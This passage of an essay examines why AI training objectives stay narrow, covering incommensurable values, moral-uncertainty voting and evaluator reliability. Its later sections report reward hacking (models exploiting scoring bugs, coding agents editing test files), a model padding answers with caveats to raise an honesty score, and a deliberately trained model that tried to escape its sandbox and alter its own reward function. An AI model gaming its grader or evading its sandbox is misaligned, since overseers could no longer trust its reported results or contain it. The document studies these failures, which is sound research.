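This reply is correct, but the exchange rate is between mistakes. It affects which errors training prioritizes and doesn't change the judge's view of each case. A policy that decided every case correctly would have the highest average reward under any positive weights, so the rate matters only while the model still makes mistakes, as all real models do. A medical school that divides its teaching hours between common complaints and rare emergencies also has to decide which mistakes matter most, but its students can still learn that some duties are absolute.

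Averaging over chance outcomes caused a similar difficulty for lexical priority, because a finite penalty for an accident always permits a small enough risk of one. A judge can avoid part of that difficulty by scoring the decision instead of its outcome. If a company takes a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone to save a little money, the judge can give the decision 0 whether or not anyone dies. Training then discourages such decisions without needing an enormous penalty for a death that almost never happens. This works only if the judge can recognise the risk.

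### Two careers and a small improvement

Verdicts are harder to give when neither option is better. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the name "small-improvement argument" to a line of reasoning that several philosophers have used to show that two options can be neither better, worse nor equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

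1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with higher pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

If the original legal and musical careers were equally good, improving the legal one would make it better than the musical one. It doesn't, so the original careers aren't equally good.

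Giving each career a single score can't fit all these judgements. If neither original career is better, both must have the same score, say 5. The improved legal career must then score more than 5, say 5.1, so it also scores more than the music career. Making the improvement smaller doesn't help, since 5.001 is still more than 5.

Two scores for each career can fit them. The table gives each career a score for security and another for creative satisfaction, with totals for three different weights on security:

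| Career | Security | Creative satisfaction | Total at 40% | Total at 50% | Total at 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Law | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Music | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Improved law | 7.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Suppose every weight from 40% to 60% is reasonable, and one career is better than another only if its total is higher at every weight in that range. The improved legal career is better than the original, but neither legal career is better or worse than music. A developer who trains only on the 50% column replaces this lack of ranking with a slight preference for improved law over music.

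A reward model fitted to people's choices could predict a stronger preference than they expressed. Suppose annotators choose an improved legal career over the original 95% of the time, but split evenly when comparing either one with a career in music. If each pair receives the same number of votes, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts that the improved legal career beats the original 79% of the time and beats music 66% of the time. A policy trained to maximise that reward would recommend the improved legal career over music, although the annotators were evenly split between them. The general preference models used in Nash learning can represent that even split.

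Chang concludes that some options are on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, and that such options can still be compared. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, which begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step along the series shouldn't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang accepts that better, worse and equal may be enough for lengths and weights, but says they are not enough for values.

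### Vagueness, ignorance and the need to act

Some philosophers think the small-improvement argument shows only that "better" is vague. On this view, one of the three usual relations holds between law and music, but which one is indeterminate, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument can't be used to distinguish such indeterminacy from incomparability. John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, although other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle he relies on. Derek Parfit thought some comparisons would remain imprecise even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague.

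If the problem is that "better" is vague, each total in the table is one acceptable way to make it precise. Training on one total makes the model more definite than the values are, but it isn't a mistake about value. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats disagreements over the safety of AI systems as a problem of vagueness, and traces it through design, training and deployment.

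Others think that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and we don't know which. Goodman answers with an example of Chang's about taste. A person who has tried both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet may find neither tastier. Cream improves the pie, but the person may still not find it tastier than the sorbet. It is hard to see what the person doesn't know, since the only question is how the desserts taste to them. Defenders of the ignorance view could reply that people don't know their own tastes perfectly. If the ignorance view is right, a correct single score exists, and the difficulty is finding it.

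A practical reply is that an agent has to act even when its options are on a par. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. By this definition, a model that scores improved law at 5.1 and music at 5, and always picks law, always chooses permissibly.

The false precision can do other harm. A model that advises people would be wrong to tell them that law is the better career. If a million people followed that advice, they would all become lawyers, but if they had chosen for themselves, they would probably have divided between the careers. Learning from choices is also less reliable than it looks, because someone who picks pie over sorbet may not think that pie is better or even equally good. Goodman uses this point against Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people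 value by watching what they choose, since the proposal assumes a reward function that people may not have.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the difficulty as a failure to identify hard choices. A weighted sum always produces an answer, so it doesn't show when a choice is hard. Keeping the scores separate isn't enough either, because two options on a Pareto front may be equally good or incommensurable, or one may be plainly better. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the front, since each does better on one objective, but few people would find it hard to choose between them.

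### Rewarding a question

When someone asks a language model whether to pursue law or music, the model can explain what each career offers and ask what matters most to the person, instead of picking one. An evaluator might give that answer a reward of 1 and give 0.3 to an answer that simply picks a career. A slightly higher salary for lawyers would change neither score, because the evaluator is scoring the answers and not the careers. One answer can be better than another even when the careers they discuss are on a par.

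This weakens the argument that training on a scalar can't teach a model to handle hard choices, at least when the model can talk to someone. Wang also criticises Goodman and Chang for not discussing language models. Wang thinks these models need separate treatment because they can consider several objectives and say that a choice is hard.

Current models don't often seem to recognise an ethical difficulty and handle it suitably. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between the people affected, or missing information, and tested four models on them. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses did both, or 27.2% counting partly suitable responses. This was a small demonstration on artificial prompts, so it gives only a rough idea of how models behave in ordinary use.

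Bao and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who wants a quick briefing for the board about a suspected leak of patient data. A good response would protect the patients' privacy, ask whether the officer has authorisation and whether anyone has confirmed the leak, and then offer a template without personal details. Bao and colleagues argue that ordinary evaluations may mark a model down for asking such questions, because those evaluations reward a confident, complete answer. Developers could change what evaluations reward and still give each response one score.

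The reward for asking has to be set carefully. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and asking always earns 0.7, the model does best to ask whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. That may suit factual questions, but a hard choice may have no right answer, so the evaluator has to recognise that the choice is hard. If the evaluator rewards questions too freely, the model will learn to ask about easy choices too. Eckersley suggests that an uncertain system should take the action most likely to be best if its probability exceeds the next one's by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, a system would act if its probabilities were 70% and 30%, but ask if they were 55% and 45%.

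An evaluator can also reward a model for explaining the conflict, but Spizzirri (2026) warns in *The Specification Trap* that a model may learn to write clear and convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its decision. A model could describe both sides of every dilemma sensitively and still settle all the dilemmas the same way.

Some systems have no time to ask a person about a hard choice. Wang notes that a self-driving car's planner has to choose a path at every moment, and usually picks the one with the lowest weighted cost for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Even with enough time, a model may only be able to pass the choice on to a person. Wang argues that people can often settle a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference, but an AI agent would have to change its own objectives to do the same, which would give it a degree of autonomy its developers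 may not want.

### Voting among moral theories

Uncertainty about which moral theory is right also makes it difficult to set weights. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on several theories at once in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent flips a switch, which diverts it towards one other person. Utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed. The rival theory, a form of deontology, judges actions by rules and counts only the harm that the agent causes:

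| Theory | Flip the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The designer gives each theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is correct. The obvious way to combine the theories is to multiply each one's scores by its credence and add the results. With three people on the track and a 70% credence in utilitarianism, flipping the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2.1, so the agent flips it. But the theories have no common unit. The designer could equally well score flipping the switch at −10 under deontology instead of −1, since both scores express the same preference. Flipping would then total −3.7, and the agent would do nothing.

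Ecoffet and Lehman tried two voting systems that don't depend on these units. In Nash voting, each theory has its own network, which PPO trains to get the best results by that theory's standards. The network has a limited budget of votes to cast for or against each action, and the software multiplies its votes by the theory's credence. In the basic dilemma, both networks used their whole budgets, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were in danger. When the agent faced two dilemmas on one budget, the networks learned to save votes for the dilemma with more at stake.

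Nash voting also had trouble with compromises. In another dilemma, the agent could stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing the man was the best option under utilitarianism, and doing nothing was the best under deontology. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but Nash voting almost never chose it.

The other system, variance voting, makes a theory's votes follow its preferences. It rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same average spread, multiplies them by the credences and adds them up. With ten people on the main track and equal credences, the votes would be as follows if this were the agent's only dilemma:

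| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Combined vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Variance voting chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and its choice also depended on how many people were in danger. But adding an option that was bad under both theories could change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the basic dilemma, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but it often did nothing where it had previously flipped the switch.

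This happens because of the rescaling. In a one-step version with equal credences and one to ten people on the track, the agent flips the switch when there are more than about six. Adding the doomsday action increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that there would have to be about 32 people on the track for the agent to flip it. Nash voting didn't have this problem.

Ecoffet and Lehman show that once the spreads stop changing, variance voting is equivalent to training on a single reward, a weighted sum in which each theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. Options that shouldn't matter can affect these weights. Nash voting instead gives each theory its own reward, but it was often unstable in training.

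These experiments were simple, with one training run for each version and hand-written moral scores. The researchers also assumed that each theory can score every option. Voting can therefore help with uncertainty about which theory is right, but not if the correct theory puts some options on a par.

### Who chooses the weights

Spizzirri argues that multi-objective methods "defer commensuration", meaning they postpone weighing values against each other but don't avoid it. A content-moderation system can score freedom of expression and user safety separately, but it still has to decide whether to remove a post. Spizzirri thinks choosing one policy from the Pareto front requires implicit weights, an arbitrary choice, or human judgement on each decision, which would be impractical at scale.

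Choosing is necessary, but one choice doesn't determine an exact trade-off between values. For example, someone who prefers the more harmless of the two models that Li and colleagues trained could give helpfulness any weight up to about 85%. Further choices might narrow that range, but if some options are on a par, even a careful person's choices need not determine a single weight. Choosing arbitrarily between such options also isn't the failure that Spizzirri suggests, provided both are acceptable.

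Whether anyone can inspect the weights depends on where they are. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers, including some that ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers showed how the best rules traded off deaths against regional inequality, and left the choice to policymakers. Anyone can read the penalty in the chosen rule and argue about it. The weights in a self-driving car's planner are also explicit, but engineers usually tune them until the car performs well in test scenarios, and nobody claims that they represent a considered moral judgement.

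Training a model on a judge's verdicts avoids a fixed exchange rate between values, but the result is harder to inspect because there is no list of weights. The judge may not be able to state any, and whatever the model has learned is spread over its parameters. Spizzirri makes the same complaint about written principles that tell a model to be both helpful and harmless, since training settles the conflict inside the network in a way that even the designers can't see. Outsiders can only test the model on many similar cases and see what changes its decisions.

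The different views of hard choices also suggest different people to set the weights. If correct weights exist and we don't know them, whoever has the best evidence should set them, and the developers should publish their credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that credences could come from the designer or from a survey, and they trained their agents on many combinations of credences so that designers could change them later without retraining. If "better" is vague, developers can publish a range of reasonable weights and check whether the decision changes within that range, as it does in the career example.

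If the options are on a par, no evidence would identify the correct weights. Goodman thinks this is true of fairness. Suppose a hiring algorithm can't tell the applicants within a group apart, and 60% of one group and 30% of another are suitable. Scores of 60% and 30% would be accurate for each group, but suitable applicants from the second group would get half the score of suitable applicants from the first. Giving everyone 45% would treat suitable applicants alike but be inaccurate for both groups. Goodman says neither kind of fairness is better and they aren't equally good, so people have to commit to one, and it would be wrong to leave that to an AI. But Goodman accepts that developers can build the choice into the system once people have committed to it. The developers would have to write the chosen definition into the objective, where other people could read it and object.

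## Whether the shortage of reliable judgement explains narrow objectives better

Once people settle on a definition of fairness, someone still has to judge whether the model's answers meet it. The rival explanation for narrow AI objectives is that training needs an enormous number of judgements that are cheap to collect, consistent and hard to game, and such judgements are seldom available for ethical questions.

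ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, illustrates what plentiful judgement makes possible. *How can we tell good AI from bad?* in The Straits Times recounts how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li collected millions of human labels through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, aiming for 1,000 photographs of every kind of object. A neural network trained on them later beat its competitors by a wide margin. Almost anyone can recognise a violin, so the labels were cheap and people mostly agreed on them. Judging whether an employee should report a colleague takes longer, and two careful judges may disagree.

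Reinforcement learning needs even more judgements, because every new answer has to be scored. Lambert notes that training on verifiable rewards can go over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times. A program can score that many answers, but human judges would struggle to.

Random mistakes by the evaluator do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a good answer deserves 1 and a bad one 0, and the evaluator gives the wrong score 20% of the time at random. Good answers then average 0.8 and bad ones 0.2. The average gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 60% of its size, so training needs more samples. If the evaluator instead gives 1 to any answer that sounds confident, the model learns to sound confident, and more samples don't correct this.

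### What each explanation predicts

| Candidate constraint | Where progress should be fastest | What should happen if only the evaluator improves |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives must be differentiable | Goals with a usable slope | Little, unless the new evaluator has a usable slope |
| Objectives must be scalar | Goals with one value, or with values that trade off at a steady rate | Better results on those goals, but the same failures where values conflict |
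| Reliable judgement is scarce | Goals with a cheap and reliable check, with or without a slope | Better results even where values conflict, although the reward is still one number |

The success of training on unit tests is strong evidence against the first explanation. The other two are harder to tell apart, because tasks that are easy to check tend to involve only one value. Lambert contrasts a prompt for the sum of the primes below 20 with a prompt for an explanation of opportunity cost. A program can check the sum by comparing it with 77, while an evaluator has to judge the explanation for clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. If training works better on the first prompt, that could be because the answer is easy to check or because no values have to be traded off.

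Tasks where only one explanation applies would help show whether the need for a scalar objective or the shortage of reliable judgement better explains narrow objectives. Examples are a task with one value that is hard to check, or one with several values that are each easy to check.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has argued that tasks are easier to automate when their results are easier to verify. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his contrast between a coding agent that can restructure a whole code base in an hour and a free voice assistant that gets simple questions wrong. The evaluator explanation predicts this pattern, but the voice assistant was also an older and weaker product, so verifiability alone doesn't account for the difference.

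Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their own evaluations, leading AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This fits the evaluator explanation, since a program can't easily score a research paper. But a good paper also has to be original, rigorous and important at once, and research takes much longer than most test problems. The gap is therefore evidence against differentiability as the main constraint, but much weaker evidence about which of the other two matters more.

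Written proofs are a better test, because correctness matters above all else in a proof but is hard for a simple program to check. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason before answering. They used two sets of mathematics problems with checkable answers and two sets of tasks without them, one of which consisted of proofs. Each task came with a reference answer, and some of the rewards measured how probable that answer became after the model's reasoning, instead of checking the model's own answer.

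Using the probability itself as the reward failed on long answers. If an answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Raising each token's probability to 0.81 more than triples the answer's probability, but the reward is still practically zero. The logarithm of the probability is easier to learn from, since the same improvement raises it from −22.3 to −21.1. The logarithm was the only kind of reward that worked reasonably well on all four datasets.

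On the tasks without a checker, though, the logarithmic reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing. The reward was a scalar with a usable gradient, and proofs involved hardly any conflict of values, so under the first two explanations it should have done better. But the reward provided no way to identify a good proof that differed from the reference. Kwiatkowski and colleagues discuss several hypotheses for the disappearing reasoning, so poor evaluation may not be the whole cause. Still, Lambert mentions earlier systems that learned from whether a theorem prover accepted their proofs. Those systems were also trained for correctness, but with a different evaluator.

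### Which errors do harm

A reliable evaluator is hard to define. Developers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it scores the better answer higher. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much each language model improved. The correlation was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative. They measured improvement with another reward model, but saw similar trends when a GPT model judged the answers.

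Their mathematics explains why accuracy is such a poor guide. In a simplified model, training raises the score that a policy gives to an answer at a rate of:

probability of the answer × its advantage

Suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push if the mediocre answer earns −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Excellent | 1% | 1 | +0.014 | +0.020 |
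| Mediocre | 30% | 0.8 | +0.372 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 69% | −1 | −0.386 | −0.014 |

With the true rewards, training pushes the policy about 26 times as strongly towards the mediocre answer as towards the excellent one, because the policy already produces the mediocre answer so often. Training can then stall on mediocre answers for a very long time. An evaluator that wrongly scored the mediocre answer as bad would push the policy straight towards the excellent one.

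Other errors make almost no difference. An answer that the policy hardly ever writes has little effect on training, whatever its score. A wrong score for a poor answer usually does not matter either, as long as it is below the policy's starting average. The harmful errors are those that score a bad answer too highly. In extreme cases they lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended, but even a middling score for a bad answer can hold training back.

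Shang and colleagues used this to design a measure that ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well. An evaluator that suits one model may therefore not suit another, and developers can't choose a reward model by test score alone. This makes the shortage of good evaluators worse than the number of available judges suggests.

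### Written principles and AI judges

If human judgement is too expensive, another language model can do the judging. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early and influential example. The developers wrote a list of principles, which the model used to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A language model then read pairs of new answers and chose the one that better followed a principle, and those choices trained the reward model for reinforcement learning. The AI judge replaced people in comparisons about harmlessness, but people still made the comparisons about helpfulness.

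A rubric divides the judge's task into specific criteria. For the hospital officer who wanted a briefing about a suspected data leak, the criteria might include whether the answer protects patients' names and whether it asks if anyone has confirmed the leak. Each is easier to judge than whether the answer is good. The medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues used criteria of this kind, and even ordinary GRPO improved the model's answers, although the judge was only a frozen copy of the model. Every answer still received a scalar reward, so the improvement did not require replacing it.

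Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite work showing that self-judgement can sharpen a model's existing knowledge but can't add new information. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about ethics, so sharpening may help a lot with familiar questions. It won't help much when the judge and the policy share a blind spot.

AI judges also seem best at cases where people would agree. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld gave coding agents problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into their programs or editing the test file. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cheating, and adding tests that the agents hadn't seen improved detection very little. That is encouraging for code, but many ethical questions are difficult because they are ambiguous.

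### When the evaluator is easy to game

Anthropic ran into this problem with a reward for honesty. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the company noticed in February 2026 that its Mythos Preview model was adding many caveats because they improved its honesty score. Anthropic returned to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environment before continuing.

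In this example, honesty had its own reward, so the model didn't have to sacrifice it for kindness or any other value to get a high score. The evaluator still mistook caveats for honesty, and giving every other value its own reward would not have corrected that.

Even when a program can score millions of answers at very little cost, people still have to judge whether a high score means what the developers think it means. Lambert says that most developers train on mathematics and code without a learned reward model, partly because models are robust to over-optimisation on these tasks. But by the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could review them. It froze changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms.

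### Whether the reward fixes what a model learns

Experiments on cheating complicate the evaluator explanation, which has so far assumed that a model learns whatever the evaluator rewards. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked about such strategies, the same models gave answers that rejected them and correctly identified them as contrary to what users wanted. The models could make the right judgement, but it didn't determine what they did on the task.

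Models can also generalise from cheating in ways that nobody rewarded. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks that vary in how much harm cheating would do. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating that did minor harm, a model cheated much more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Presenting cheating as acceptable in the prompt changed how far the habit spread to the models' other behaviour. The reward for cheating was the same under both framings, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

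In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a related method with supervised fine-tuning. Some training examples contained code that passed the supplied tests but failed on other inputs, and the researchers changed the prompts for those examples to ask for that kind of code. When tested without that request, the model was less likely to cheat and kept most of the useful skills it had learned from the examples. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tried.

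A likely reason is that the request leaves the model with less to learn. If cheating has a probability of 5% under an ordinary prompt, the loss on an example of it is about 3.0. If an explicit request raises the probability to 80%, the loss is only about 0.22, so training is likely to change the model's general behaviour much less. This would also explain why the prompts that worked best were those that most strongly brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning.

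However, inoculation can leave the behaviour hidden. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 still misbehaved under some system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. A test without those prompts would overstate the method's success.

Anthropic found a similar dependence on context when it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed some form of cheating. In demanding simulations, the model tried to escape its simulated sandbox, attack infrastructure and change its own reward function, as Xataka reports, while Anthropic's production models did none of this. But Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* explains that the model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, behaved no worse than the regular one on tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt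 said that its answer would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader.

Judging by the evidence, Hacker Opus seems to have learned that a grader's score overrides its other values, rather than to have learned bad values. This suggests that a badly designed reward may corrupt behaviour in some settings while leaving it intact in others. Not every model trained on verifiable rewards becomes fixated on its grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied a test by Apollo Research and OpenAI to the open model Olmo 3. The test uses made-up documents to teach a model that its grader wants one thing while its users want, or the law requires, something else. It then tracks which of them the model tries to satisfy at different stages of reinforcement learning. The effect from the original study did not appear in Olmo 3.

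Cheating rates also differ greatly between released models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers reward hacking in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the reward hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

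A low cheating rate might come from better checks, the framing of training tasks, good examples or something else entirely. All developers presumably minimise a scalar loss, but their training methods differ and are mostly undisclosed, so a low rate isn't enough to show that a developer has better evaluators. The rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, on which the most trustworthy model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an 11% chance of cheating. Its rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%. One of the benchmark's authors says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem. The figures show that modern training doesn't inevitably produce heavy cheating, but they give very little evidence about why some models cheat less.

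### A better judge and a single number

Defenders of the scalar explanation can object that a better evaluator still produces one number. An experiment by Shang and colleagues partly supports this objection. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. A program could check each instruction, so the evaluation was reliable. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and another gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

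When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half marks for following only one could lead it to learn just the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. Both rewards tended to work when the instructions were about equally easy. With all-or-nothing scoring, though, a model that hardly ever follows both instructions has few successes to learn from.

Perfect checks were not enough here, because somebody had to choose how to combine them. Both rewards were scalars and one of them worked, so the difficulty was in finding a good formula for the single number. When ethical values conflict, choosing that formula is itself an ethical judgement, which developers would still have to make even with an accurate judge of each separate value.

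The need for a single number may also make the judgements less reliable. Marking an answer out of ten for overall goodness is probably harder than saying whether it is true and whether it is cruel. Two judges who agree on both questions may still give different overall marks because they weigh truth and kindness differently. In a reward model's training data, this difference looks like inconsistency, even though each judge is consistent. Safe RLHF avoided some of this problem by using separate comparisons.

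A direct test would vary the judges and the form of their judgements independently. Some models could learn from one overall mark and others from separate marks that training combines only later. Experts would judge half the models of each kind, and hurried non-experts would judge the rest. If the main constraint is a shortage of reliable judgement, replacing the non-experts with experts should help a great deal with either kind of mark. If it is the reduction of judgement to a single number, models trained on experts' overall marks should still fail where values conflict, and those trained on experts' separate marks should do much better.
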